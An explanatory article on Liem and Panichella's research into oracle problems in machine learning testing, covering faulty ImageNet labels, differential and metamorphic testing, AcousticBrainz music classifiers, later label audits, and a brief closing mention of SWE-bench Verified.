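# Cynthia Liem and Annibale Panichella on Oracle Problems in Machine Learning Testing

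## What a test oracle is, and how labelled data becomes one

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its results with the correct ones. Testers call the source of correct results a test oracle. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and its oracle is usually a dataset that people have labelled by hand. Cynthia Liem and Annibale Panichella, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, argue that testers should test this dataset too.

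In their workshop paper *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (2020), Liem and Panichella claim that dataset labels work as an oracle that may itself be faulty, and that software engineers need methods for finding those faults. Liem works on multimedia computing and, in an interview with ict-research.nl, *Reducing blind spots* (2025), describes research on data quality, how people annotate data, and whether the patterns a system finds mean anything. Panichella's personal web page, *Annibale Panichella*, lists software testing and the testing of AI systems among other interests.

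### Checking a program's answers

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. They trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The procedure can be a line of code, a formal specification, or a person who looks at the screen and knows what should be there. Very often it is a person, which makes testing slow and expensive.

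A function that sorts numbers is easy to check. Given 3, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 3. Even with a million numbers, the tester doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. The tester can go through the output once to check that each number is at least as large as the one before it, and use a count to check that all the original numbers are still there. A program that computes a digit of pi further out than anybody has gone is harder to check, because if it prints a 7, nobody can tell from the 7 alone whether it is right.

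In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs like the pi program "non-testable". Weyuker argued that testers tend to assume they have an oracle, although for many programs none exists, or working out the right answer takes more effort than is practical, which is known as the oracle problem. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues cite a similar remark by Weyuker and Martin Davis that people would have no reason to write the program if they knew the correct answer.

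"Non-testable" is a little too strong, because a tester who doesn't know the right answer can still recognise some wrong ones. A rule for doing this is called a partial oracle. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) gives the crudest example, the rule that a crash is never the right answer.

In differential testing, McKeeman's own subject, the tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. McKeeman did this with compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a machine can run, by feeding machine-generated C code to several of them. One compiler could not handle a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, an input few people would have thought to try. The method can raise false alarms, since the C standard leaves some choices open and two correct compilers may therefore differ.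 It can also miss faults, because versions of a program that share an error will agree with each other. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites 1986 work by Knight and Leveson on separate versions of a program that contain the same errors.

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the output is known, and checks for that effect. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run both ways. If the tester swaps the start and the goal, the length of the path should stay the same. If it changes, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the true length. A program that always answered "12" would pass this check, so a tester wants several such relations.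 Liu and colleagues tried the technique on five Java programs with deliberately inserted faults, using university students as testers, and a small number of varied relations caught about as many faults as a full oracle did. This is encouraging, but they chose programs with clear specifications that the students already understood. Relations for machine learning are looser. Zhang and colleagues report work on self-driving cars in which the steering angle should stay roughly the same when the tester adds rain or fog to the picture of the road, so the tester has to choose a threshold for how much it may change.

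### How a classifier learns from labels

About 120 of the 144 papers on machine learning testing in that survey concern supervised learning. In supervised learning, the developer starts with inputs x₁, …, xₘ and their labels c(x₁), …, c(xₘ), where the function c maps every possible input to its correct label. Nobody can write c down, so training searches for a model h that closely approximates it, including on inputs outside the dataset.

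Developers normally split the data into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. They use the validation data to guide choices that aren't made by training, such as how large the model should be. They hold back the test data until the end, then use it to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. All three parts come with labels, which are called ground truth in machine learning.

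A classifier is a model whose labels are categories. For an input x, it typically produces a vector of confidences ŷ, where each entry ŷᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and the entries add up to 1. With three classes, a photograph might yield 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". Scoring usually depends only on how the classes rank by probability, not on the size of the probabilities.

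The term "ground truth" can mislead because it means different things in software testing and machine learning. Barr and colleagues use it for an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer, and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. They judge a real oracle D by comparing it with G. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any behaviour a. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). In machine learning, "ground truth" usually refers to a file of labels that somebody made, which is a real oracle D rather than the ideal G. Much of Liem and Panichella's case rests on this difference.

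### ImageNet and its labels

Their example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Jia Deng, Li Fei-Fei and colleagues introduced in 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets and records how the sets relate, for instance that a whippet is a kind of dog. ImageNet had grown to 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

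From 2010, the organisers ran a yearly contest on part of ImageNet. The 2012 edition, ILSVRC2012, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes, with one label per image. A deep neural network won for the first time that year, with an error of 16.4% against 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers continued to use the 2012 data as a standard benchmark for new vision models, and they commonly report results on the validation images.

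To label photographs, the team typed the name of a category into image search engines in several languages and collected the results. They then gave paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a definition of the category and asked whether each picture contained such an object. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for hard categories such as Burmese cats than for cats in general, and the team kept a picture if enough workers said yes. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of about 0.3%.

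That figure is reassuring only about the question the workers answered, which was a yes-or-no question about a category that a search query had already picked. They did not say what else was in the picture, or whether another of the 1,000 names would suit it better, so a label can pass this check and still be a poor answer to "what is this a picture of?"

The organisers knew about part of the difficulty. Their example is a photograph labelled "strawberry" that shows a strawberry and an apple, where a model has no way of telling which fruit to name. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, an oracle that accepts only "strawberry" here is sound but incomplete, since it turns down a true answer. The contest therefore let a model offer five guesses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five. Russakovsky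 and colleagues write the second as an error rate over N images:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 otherwise, so one match among the five guesses is enough to count as correct. Allowing five guesses helps when the label is true but partial, but much less when it is false. If a photograph of an apple is wrongly labelled "strawberry", a model that identifies the apple scores a point only if "strawberry" is also among its five guesses.

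By this measure the contest was a great success. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained human gets about 5% wrong.

### Why the labels need testing

Liem and Panichella begin with ordinary software, where the oracle is separate from the program. Developers may write the tests before or after the code. Someone who has never seen the code can supply the expected answers, as when an accountant works out by hand what a tax program should print.

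Supervised learning removes that freedom, because the labels are used to produce the program and so must exist before it. The developer chooses a structure for the model, which Liem and Panichella describe as decision logic without weights, and training on the labelled examples sets the weights. Training the same structure on different labels produces a different program.

Liem and Panichella accept that developers seem to have no oracle problem while training and scoring a model, since every image in the dataset has a label that serves as the right answer. But the problem returns with new inputs. Nobody has labelled the street that a car's camera will film tomorrow, and even strong models make mistakes on new inputs that no human would make. The dataset has an oracle problem too, because the people who labelled it could be wrong, and a perfectly trained model would reproduce their mistakes.

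Holding back a test set does not help much with this. The test labels come from the same search queries and the same kind of vote as the training labels, so a mistake that the labellers made consistently will appear in both. A model that learns the mistake will then score better on the affected examples than one that avoids it. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, which builds on Liem and Panichella, makes the related point that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still do the wrong thing.

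This was less new in 2020 than the paper's title might suggest. Zhang and colleagues had already listed the data, along with the code and the software libraries, as a place where bugs can occur, and Liem and Panichella themselves say that people had long known of errors in ImageNet. They mostly describe the problem in a new way, but the new description is useful. "Bad data" sounds like something that makes a model worse, which a test would then reveal, but a bad oracle also makes the test unreliable.

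### Three levels of flaw

Liem and Panichella sort the flaws into three levels. Syntactic flaws concern the form of the data. ILSVRC2012 numbers its classes from 0 to 999, so a label of 1000, or the word "cat" in place of a number, would be a syntactic flaw. Semantic flaws concern meaning, such as a photograph of a wolf labelled "husky", or two annotators using different names for the same kind of object. Conceptual flaws concern the categories themselves, and a label can follow the annotation rules exactly and still not belong in the dataset.

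ImageNet's categories for people are the best-known conceptual case. They come from WordNet, which dates from the last century and contains racial and sexual slurs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) recounts how the team that built ImageNet in 2009 removed every synset whose dictionary entry carried a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory". Some slurs had no such warning and stayed. Other categories had harmless names but were unsuitable for a dataset meant to teach visual recognition. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), the team announced in September 2019 that it would remove half of the 1.5 million images in the "person" categories.

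Semantic and conceptual issues are not always easy to tell apart. In the ict-research.nl interview, Liem mentions that many music classifiers learn from annotations suggesting that pieces in a major key are happy, which they need not be. One could call those labels wrong, or object to inferring mood from key at all. Liem and Panichella mostly treat the two levels together, as "higher-level" issues. Some faults fit none of the levels well. Seca gives the example of an election poll that reaches only people with landlines. Every answer may be recorded correctly, but the sample still misrepresents the voters.

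The sorting is useful because, according to Liem and Panichella, software can find and repair syntactic flaws automatically, while flaws at the higher levels have traditionally needed human judgement. A program can reject the label 1000 without examining the image, because it needs only the rule that labels run from 0 to 999. Repair is harder than they suggest, since the rule does not identify the class the annotator meant. Rejecting "husky" requires someone who knows what a husky looks like, and rejecting a whole category requires someone to ask what the system is for and whom it might hurt. The 2009 filter replaced that judgement with a formal rule, searching the dictionary entries for certain words and letting through whatever lacked them. Because people cannot thoroughly inspect more than a million images either, the 2020 paper looks for ways to let software choose which ones a person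 should examine.

### A wrong oracle and a missing one

Other writers say that machine learning simply lacks oracles. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* states that machine learning systems have no defined expected values to compare their outputs with, partly because the outputs can vary from run to run. This is true for a new photograph that nobody has labelled, but a photograph in the ILSVRC2012 validation set has a label that serves as its expected value, although the label may be wrong.

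A tester who has no oracle can use differential or metamorphic testing to catch at least some wrong outputs. If the oracle exists but is wrong, the test still runs and prints a score, so nothing prompts the tester to look further. The tester then needs some other sign of the fault, such as several good models all giving the same answer when the label is different.

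## Finding errors when the ground truth is wrong or missing

Liem and Panichella search ILSVRC2012 for signs of faulty labels, using a method adapted from differential testing. Earlier testers had run one model on several software libraries and treated disagreement as a sign of a fault in a library. Liem and Panichella keep the library fixed and vary the model. They reason that if several accurate models disagree with a label in the same way, the label may be at fault.

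### Four models and 50,000 photographs

Liem and Panichella chose four well-known image classifiers: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and ResNet101. The number in each name is the number of layers in the network. They downloaded weights that the models' makers had trained on the ILSVRC2012 training images, then ran each model on the 50,000 validation images. All four had a top-5 accuracy above 90%.

Two models that each get 90% of the images right can get different images wrong, so equal accuracy doesn't make them interchangeable. Liem and Panichella compare four such models to experts who know the same material but notice different things in it. If one expert disagrees with a label, that expert may have a blind spot, but this explanation is less likely when all four disagree.

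Liem and Panichella kept the 2,269 images (4.5%) whose label appeared in none of the four models' top-five lists. If each model had failed independently on a random 10% of the 50,000 images, all four would have failed together on only about 5. Each model actually missed fewer than 5,000, so at least 45% of each model's misses were common to all four. Bad labels could cause this overlap, but so could difficult photographs or models that are too much alike. VGG16 and VGG19 are two sizes of one design, and so are the two ResNets, so the four may be closer to two independent models.

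### Reading the shared failures

To tell one kind of failure from another, Liem and Panichella compute the entropy of each prediction, a measure from information theory:

H(ŷ) = −Σᵢ ŷᵢ log₂ ŷᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the model's confidence in class i, and a class with zero confidence adds nothing to the sum. A model that puts all its confidence in one class has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, and an even split over all 1,000 classes gives the maximum, log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits. The photograph that scored 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog" has an entropy of about 1.16 bits. Entropy depends only on how widely the confidence is spread, so two models that are certain of different classes both score 0, and a tester has to compare the predicted classes as well.

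When all four models fail with high entropy, Liem and Panichella suspect that the image shows nothing recognisable. Their example is a photograph labelled "kneepad". The software crops each photograph to the 224 by 224 pixels the models need, and here it cut out the kneepad and left a white patch. The people who labelled the photograph had seen all of it, and their label may well be right. The fault is in the cropping, but it affects the score in the same way as a wrong label.

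Low entropy combined with agreement suggests that something else in the picture is more prominent than the labelled object. For example, all four models gave "baseball" a confidence of 1.0 for an image labelled "bucket". This is the same problem as with the strawberry and apple, but here allowing five guesses doesn't help, because the models put practically no confidence in anything except the baseball.

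Liem and Panichella also counted failures by class. The worst class was "velvet", where all four models missed the label on 18 of the 50 validation images, followed by "spotlight" and "letter opener" with 16 each. Velvet is a material, so a picture of it nearly always shows some object made of velvet. For one such image, VGG16 ranked "wallet" first, ResNet101 ranked "purse" first, and ResNet50 and VGG19 both ranked "doormat" first. ResNet50 gave "doormat" a confidence of 0.90 and VGG19 gave it 0.35, so the image fits neither of the entropy patterns and a person has to inspect it.

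Their last pattern is consistent confusion between two classes, which suggests that the labels overlap. They counted wrong first guesses and found that the most common was "notebook" for an image labelled "laptop". This happened 114 times out of a possible 200 (50 images and four models), roughly the rate of a coin toss, but the models' confidence was not evenly split on every image. On one laptop photograph, all four models gave "laptop" a confidence above 0.95. On another, all four ranked "notebook" first, with confidences between 0.72 and 0.82. Top-5 accuracy hides the problem because the other name came second in both cases. The next most common confusion, with 102 cases, was between two swimwear classes both named "maillot", which an earlier researcher had reported as a bug in the data.

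These examples are a bad crop, a true but incomplete label, a class that is hard to photograph, and two pairs of classes that overlap. None is a photograph with a plainly false label, so the method seems better at finding cases where assigning one label to each image doesn't work than at finding annotators' mistakes.

### Searching the class names

One can look for overlapping classes in the class list itself, without running a model. Liem and Panichella looked up the 1,000 class names in WordNet and found 6 pairs of homonyms, which share a name but differ in meaning, such as crane the bird and crane the machine. They also found 11 pairs of synonyms, including "laptop, notebook", and 2 pairs of meronyms, where one thing is part of the other, such as "castle, stone wall".

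The *Dataset Card for ImageNet* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists both "cardigan", the garment, and "Cardigan", the dog. A program that stores classes by name instead of number could easily merge these homonyms.

The synonyms are much less convincing. Open English Wordnet, a current version of the database, treats the pair "cock, hammer" as synonyms only as names for a part of a gun. ImageNet's "cock" is evidently the bird, since it comes just before "hen" on the list. Open English Wordnet also lists "coil" and "ringlet", another of the pairs, as words for a spiral shape, but ImageNet's ringlet is a butterfly. "Loggerhead turtle" and "Caretta" are the same animal, but the list in Hugging Face's card already has them as two names for a single class. The pair "corn, acorn" is harder to explain, as the words are more alike in spelling than in meaning. The search apparently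 matched names without checking which meaning the class has.

Matching meanings instead would not have fixed this. Synonyms share a synset, and every ImageNet class is a separate synset, so an exact search would find no synonyms. It would also miss the overlap between laptops and notebooks. The search for parts was incomplete too, missing "car wheel" and "beach wagon" (a station wagon), which Liem and Panichella use elsewhere in the paper as an example of two classes that appear together. Counting how often the models confuse two classes looks like the better way to find overlaps, and WordNet can then help explain them.

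### What the models cannot reveal

Liem and Panichella do not report how many of the 2,269 labels are wrong, a question later researchers studied with other methods. They also do not compare the selected images with a random sample. If a person found bad labels in, say, 40% of the selected images and 5% of a random sample, the method would clearly save work. Without such figures, the evidence for it is a handful of well-chosen examples.

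A more basic difficulty is that the models learned from the same labelling scheme they are supposed to check. If they learned the annotators' consistent mistakes, their predictions agree with the wrong labels and the images are left off the list. The top-five rule shortens the list further. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labelled "husky". Any reasonable model would probably have "husky" in its top five, so the image would count as a success even if all four models ranked "wolf" first. The method is therefore weakest on mistakes between similar classes, which an untrained annotator is most likely to make.

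The four models can also make the opposite error, rejecting a good label because they share a weakness, and only a person can tell such a label from a bad one. Liem and Panichella accept that deciding whether an issue matters will always take human judgement. They present the method as a way to rank cases for review, which covers more cases and is more systematic than a person working alone. This is a fair reply about false alarms, since a reviewer can dismiss them and 2,269 images are far fewer than 50,000. It doesn't help with errors that the models reproduce, because the reviewer never sees them.

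### Music classifiers with no ground truth

The ImageNet method needs labels for the models to disagree with. *Can't trust the feeling?* (Liem and Mostert, 2020) examined classifiers running on recordings that nobody had labelled. The data came from AcousticBrainz, a public database that the non-profit MetaBrainz Foundation ran with Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Because copyright prevents people from sharing most commercial music, AcousticBrainz users ran analysis software on their own files and uploaded only the results. Classifiers then used these results to estimate each recording's genre, mood, danceability and other properties, with a confidence for each label.

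The classifiers had done well in the laboratory, on datasets of a few hundred to a few thousand recordings. Liem and Mostert had 1,805,912 entries from a copy of the database dated January 2015, but they had neither the correct answers nor the audio. They wanted to know whether the classifiers had construct validity, meaning whether a score for "happy" measures happiness in music. The term comes from psychology, where researchers similarly can't observe traits like conscientiousness directly, so they check whether a questionnaire's scores relate to other measurements as theory predicts.

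A partial oracle can use expected relations of the same kind, although in music they are less strict than in ordinary software. Swapping the ends of a path must leave its length unchanged, but the reasonable belief that aggressive music is not relaxed may have exceptions.

Liem and Mostert first compared classifiers that were supposed to detect the same thing. AcousticBrainz had three genre classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, and several genres appeared in more than one of them. Given the same recordings, two jazz classifiers should give high scores to the same ones. Liem and Mostert measured this agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The highest correlation was only .29, between two classical music classifiers. The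 correlation was .02 for one pair of jazz classifiers and −.07 for a pair of rock classifiers.

The mood classifiers did better. "Aggressive" and "not relaxed" correlated at .59, and "acoustic" and "not electronic" at .58. But "happy" and "not sad" correlated at only .13, so the software could easily label a recording both happy and sad.

These are very poor results, but a correlation is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which classifier is wrong. If two rock classifiers disagree, either or both could be wrong, or each could have learned a different idea of rock from its training data. The categories themselves may also be flawed. Liem and Mostert point out that musicologists have criticised the notion of genre, and that psychologists have found that sad music doesn't always make people sad. Finding out which classifier is wrong requires some labels. Liem and Mostert cite earlier work that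 tested several well-known genre classifiers on independently labelled collections and found that they did not generalise well to new music.

### The same recording, uploaded twice

Their second check doesn't require agreement on what counts as rock. Many users had uploaded results for the same recording, and a classifier should give that recording nearly the same "rock" score each time, however the genre is defined. This is a metamorphic relation, since using a different copy of the file or another version of the software should have little or no effect on the score. Liem and Mostert found 299,097 recordings with more than one submission, for a total of 941,018 submissions.

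They measured stability in two ways. One was the variance of the confidence scores for each recording, averaged over all recordings, with more weight given to those with more submissions. The other was the entropy of the winning labels across a recording's submissions, scaled to run from 0, when the label is always the same, to 1, when the labels are evenly split. A classifier that labels recordings "male" or "female" looked stable by the first measure but unstable by the second, apparently because its confidences stayed so close to 0.5 that a tiny change was enough to flip the label.

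The genre classifiers were stable, but a classifier that gives every recording the same label would be perfectly stable too. Liem and Mostert therefore measured how evenly each classifier used its labels over the whole database, and found that the genre classifiers were heavily biased. One of them labeled a large share of the recordings as electronic music. This bias may also explain some of the low correlations, since a score that hardly varies can't track another score very well.

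### Spikes in the scores

Liem and Mostert then noticed that some confidence scores were far too common. More than a quarter of all submissions had a score for "relaxed" between 0.805 and 0.815. Scores for "acoustic" and "electronic" had similar spikes, and scores for "sad" had a smaller one. Either users had uploaded a lot of very similar music, or something in the software was repeatedly producing the same number.

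To decide between these, they compared submissions inside each spike with submissions outside all four. For each property, such as genre or file format, they worked out how often each value occurred in the two groups, giving two distributions p and q, and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

distance(p, q) = √((D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2)

Here m is the average of p and q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The distance is 0 when the two groups have the same make-up and can rise to 1. For genre they used a smaller set of 402,279 submissions with genre tags from three outside sources, and the same spikes appeared there. Liem and Mostert obtained these distances:

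| Property | Acoustic | Relaxed | Electronic | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software build | .70 | .62 | .69 | .24 |
| Bit rate | .42 | .32 | .39 | .17 |
| Audio format | .34 | .26 | .32 | .06 |
| Length of recording | .15 | .15 | .15 | .32 |
| Genre | .12–.14 | .09–.12 | .11–.13 | .11–.14 |

For three of the four classifiers, the build of the analysis software separates the spike from the rest far better than genre does. The exception is the "sad" spike, for which recording length shows the largest difference. Between builds, the step that turns sound into measurements had changed, but the mood classifiers that use those measurements had not. People who evaluate a classifier rarely report the version of that earlier step.

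This is good evidence, but not proof, that the spikes come from the software rather than the music. Nobody assigned builds to users at random, so people with a certain build may also have preferred certain file formats, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Liem and Mostert acknowledge this and call for controlled experiments. A Delft thesis, *More than a feeling?*, applied similar checks to a dataset combining AcousticBrainz and Spotify data and also found unexpected patterns.

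As MetaBrainz noted on its blog, a team at the University of California, Irvine, had already used these AcousticBrainz scores to argue that pop songs became less positive between 1985 and 2015, and the BBC had covered the result. Liem and Mostert's findings don't refute that argument, since errors could cancel out over many thousands of songs. But they might not if older and newer songs reached the database through different software or file formats.

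### The end of AcousticBrainz

MetaBrainz decided to close AcousticBrainz in 2022. The team wrote in its announcement, *AcousticBrainz*, that the data was too poor to be of much use. The estimates of musical key were accurate only for some styles, the tempo was wrong for many recordings, and neither came with a measure of confidence to show which values to trust. The genre models had not worked well, and attempts to build better ones had failed to cover the full range of music. The team also lacked the money and developers to start again. It did not mention Liem and Mostert's study, which had not examined the key and tempo estimates.

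A developer's comment under the announcement shows a limit of the stability check. The project had deliberately collected duplicate submissions, hoping they would expose bad data, but the errors in key and tempo were mostly the same in every submission of a recording. A check that looks for differences between submissions can't detect errors they all share.

Some users thought the closure was a mistake. In MetaBrainz's forum, one argued that imperfect data was still useful if it worked for most popular music, and another was satisfied with the key and tempo values for a personal collection. The developers wanted to recommend songs, which one of them said required over 90% accuracy. Both sides could be right, because the accuracy an estimate needs depends on its use.

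### How often developers use metamorphic testing

Few people who build machine learning systems seem to regularly use checks that need no labels, though such checks ought to appeal to them. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues examined 2,018 test files from open-source machine learning projects and found that metamorphic testing was the main technique in 67 (3.3%). Almost half the files only checked that the code ran without crashing. The 3.3% figure is rough because an AI model assigned each file a single technique, and when two of the researchers labelled 35 files themselves, they agreed with the model on 17. They considered most of its other answers defensible.

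Of the 100 practitioners in their survey, which began in August 2025, 94 had heard of metamorphic testing and 75 had used it, most of them infrequently. Respondents who avoided specialised testing tools complained that the tools took a lot of effort to integrate and didn't fit well into their work. Developers who use the technique tend to write the check by hand. For example, GluonNLP's developers, who make a library for processing text, run a model on an input and on the same input with its rows and columns swapped, then check that the outputs match once the second is swapped back.

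*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of research on models that process program code, found that industry adoption of metamorphic testing was limited and that most evaluations were academic. *The acceptance, use, and perceptions of metamorphic testing* (2025), a survey of open-source developers, found that those who expected the technique to be useful and easy used it more often, and recommended tools that help developers find suitable relations. Finding these relations is the hard part because someone has to know enough about music, roads, or program code to say what should stay the same.

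## What accuracy leaves out, and whether mutation testing can judge a test set

Most developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled test data. Liem and Panichella object to this measure even when every label is correct, because it ignores most of a model's output and treats the 1,000 ImageNet classes as unrelated.

### What a high score can hide

Their most extreme example is an imaginary model that gives "triceratops" a confidence of 0.99 for every photograph, but always has the labelled class among its top five guesses. Its top-5 accuracy would be 100%, but its top-1 accuracy would be only 0.1%, because 50 of the 50,000 validation images are labelled "triceratops". A developer who looked at both numbers would notice the problem. Top-1 accuracy also ignores confidence, though the effect is milder, since a correct first guess counts the same at a confidence of 0.3 as at 1.0.

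Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad, though a person would worry more if a model confused a miniature poodle with a beer bottle than with a standard poodle. Training labels don't capture this difference either. Software turns each label into a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class, so the lists for any two classes are equally far apart.

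Liem and Panichella's next objection concerns training itself. A classifier's training normally tries to minimise a loss, which for one image is

loss = −ln ŷ_c

where ŷ_c is the model's confidence in the labelled class c. Take a photograph labelled "beach wagon", in which the car's wheels are also visible. A confidence of 1.0 in "beach wagon" gives a loss of 0. A confidence of 0.6, with the other 0.4 on "car wheel", gives a loss of 0.51, although both objects are there. Liem and Panichella conclude that training pushes a model to be blind to the wheels.

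This is only partly right, because training minimises the average loss over many images. Suppose annotators had labelled 60% of such photographs "beach wagon" and 40% "car wheel", with no visible pattern. A model would then do best with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, which give an average loss of 0.67, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.85. So high confidence reduces the average loss only where the label is predictable. But because the confidences have to add up to 1, the model cannot give both labels a confidence near 1, even when a car and its wheels are both certainly in the picture.

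The choice of classes also affects what the score measures. More than 100 of the 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, and each class has 50 validation images, so over a tenth of the score depends on telling dogs apart. Liem and Panichella accept that this is not necessarily a problem for an academic benchmark, but they object to treating a high score as evidence that a model understands what is in a camera image.

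### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels were wrong in ImageNet and nine other datasets. They used confident learning, which compares a model's confidences with the given labels to estimate how often images of one class are labeled as another. It then selects the images where the model's confidence in the given label falls furthest below its confidence in another class.

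The method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Northcutt and colleagues showed each one to five workers on Mechanical Turk, who could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone, which gave 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the validation set. In 1,428 of these, most workers preferred the model's suggestion. In another 597, most said both labels applied, so the given label was true but incomplete.

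Experts then reviewed 1,934 images, about half of them flagged, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Liem and Panichella's study lacks this comparison, which shows that a model's disagreement with a label, at least as confident learning measures it, is a useful guide to where the errors are. But such a search also misses many errors. The unflagged images made up 89% of the dataset, so a 16% error rate among them adds about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, for a total near 20%.

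Much of that 20% consists of incomplete labels. Among the unflagged images, the experts judged that both labels applied in 9.1% of cases and rejected the given label in only 6.9%. Counting only rejected labels in both groups lowers the total to roughly 9%.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in Prague have since relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and showed them suggestions from models. The annotators marked every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice at once. The group found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. Their earlier work on 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), had put the last figure at about 5%.

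These numbers are not final either. The annotators were not experts on animals, and the suggestions may have influenced them. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines once, but they had to revise them during the work because new problems kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

Labels can also make models look worse than they are. Researchers built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure, and models scored lower on it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNetV2 having a larger share of images with several valid labels.

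Label errors are most concentrated in test sets built from images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, back to the validation set. Of the 5,464 with a settled new annotation, 32% had no correct label. This supports Liem and Panichella's idea of looking for bad labels among the images that models get wrong. It also means that a low score on ImageNet-Hard can come from bad labels as well as from the model's weaknesses.

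### Whether corrected labels change the ranking

Developers mostly use a benchmark to choose between models, so a few thousand wrong labels might not matter if they lowered every model's score equally. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 models and found that correcting or removing the errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged.

The ranking on the 1,428 correctable images was very different. NASNet, a large model, ranked first of the 34 when scored by the original labels and 29th when scored by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Some reversal is expected because a single guess cannot match both labels, but this doesn't explain why NASNet matched the wrong labels so often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the annotators' consistent mistakes. They leave open whether this happens in training or because developers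 chose model designs by their scores on these same labels.

They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if correctable errors made up about 9% of the test data instead of 2.9%. ImageNet is a carefully made dataset, and a company's own data could easily have an error rate that high.

Volkov and colleagues got similar results for ten newer models. The table shows the accuracy of six of these models, in percent. The first two columns leave out images that show none of the classes. The last column covers 2,763 images whose only correct label differs from the original one.

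| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 35.58 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | 36.30 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 36.74 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 | 42.60 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82 | 88.43 | 42.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 46.11 |

The top two models keep their places, but EffNetV2 drops from third to fifth, behind both versions of SigLIP2. EVA-02 has the best overall score of the ten but the worst on the mislabelled images, where GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, does best. Part of the rise under the new labels comes from easier scoring, since a guess now counts as correct if it matches any valid label, and "laptop" and "notebook" are treated as the same label. The annotators' access to model suggestions may also have favoured some kinds of model over others.

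### Whether a perfect model should exist

Liem and Panichella argue that a model whose first guess matched every ILSVRC2012 label "should not exist at all" in safety-critical uses such as driving a car, because it would treat ambiguous pictures as unambiguous.

The later audits support the claim better than this reasoning does. To score 100%, a model would have to reproduce the original labels on about 6,000 validation images whose labels Volkov and colleagues' annotators consider wrong, including 1,886 that show none of the classes. Recognising what the images show would not be enough, so the model would need to have learned the original annotators' habits or memorised the answers.

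The argument from ambiguity is weaker. Top-1 accuracy does not depend on how confident the model is, so a model could give its first guess a confidence of only 0.4 on every ambiguous picture and still score 100%. Liem and Panichella also ran no deployment experiment, so they have no evidence that a higher score makes a car less safe. They do have a good case for the smaller claim that ImageNet accuracy should not be used as a safety test.

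### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmarks for language models have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see, which serve as the oracle. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026 for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

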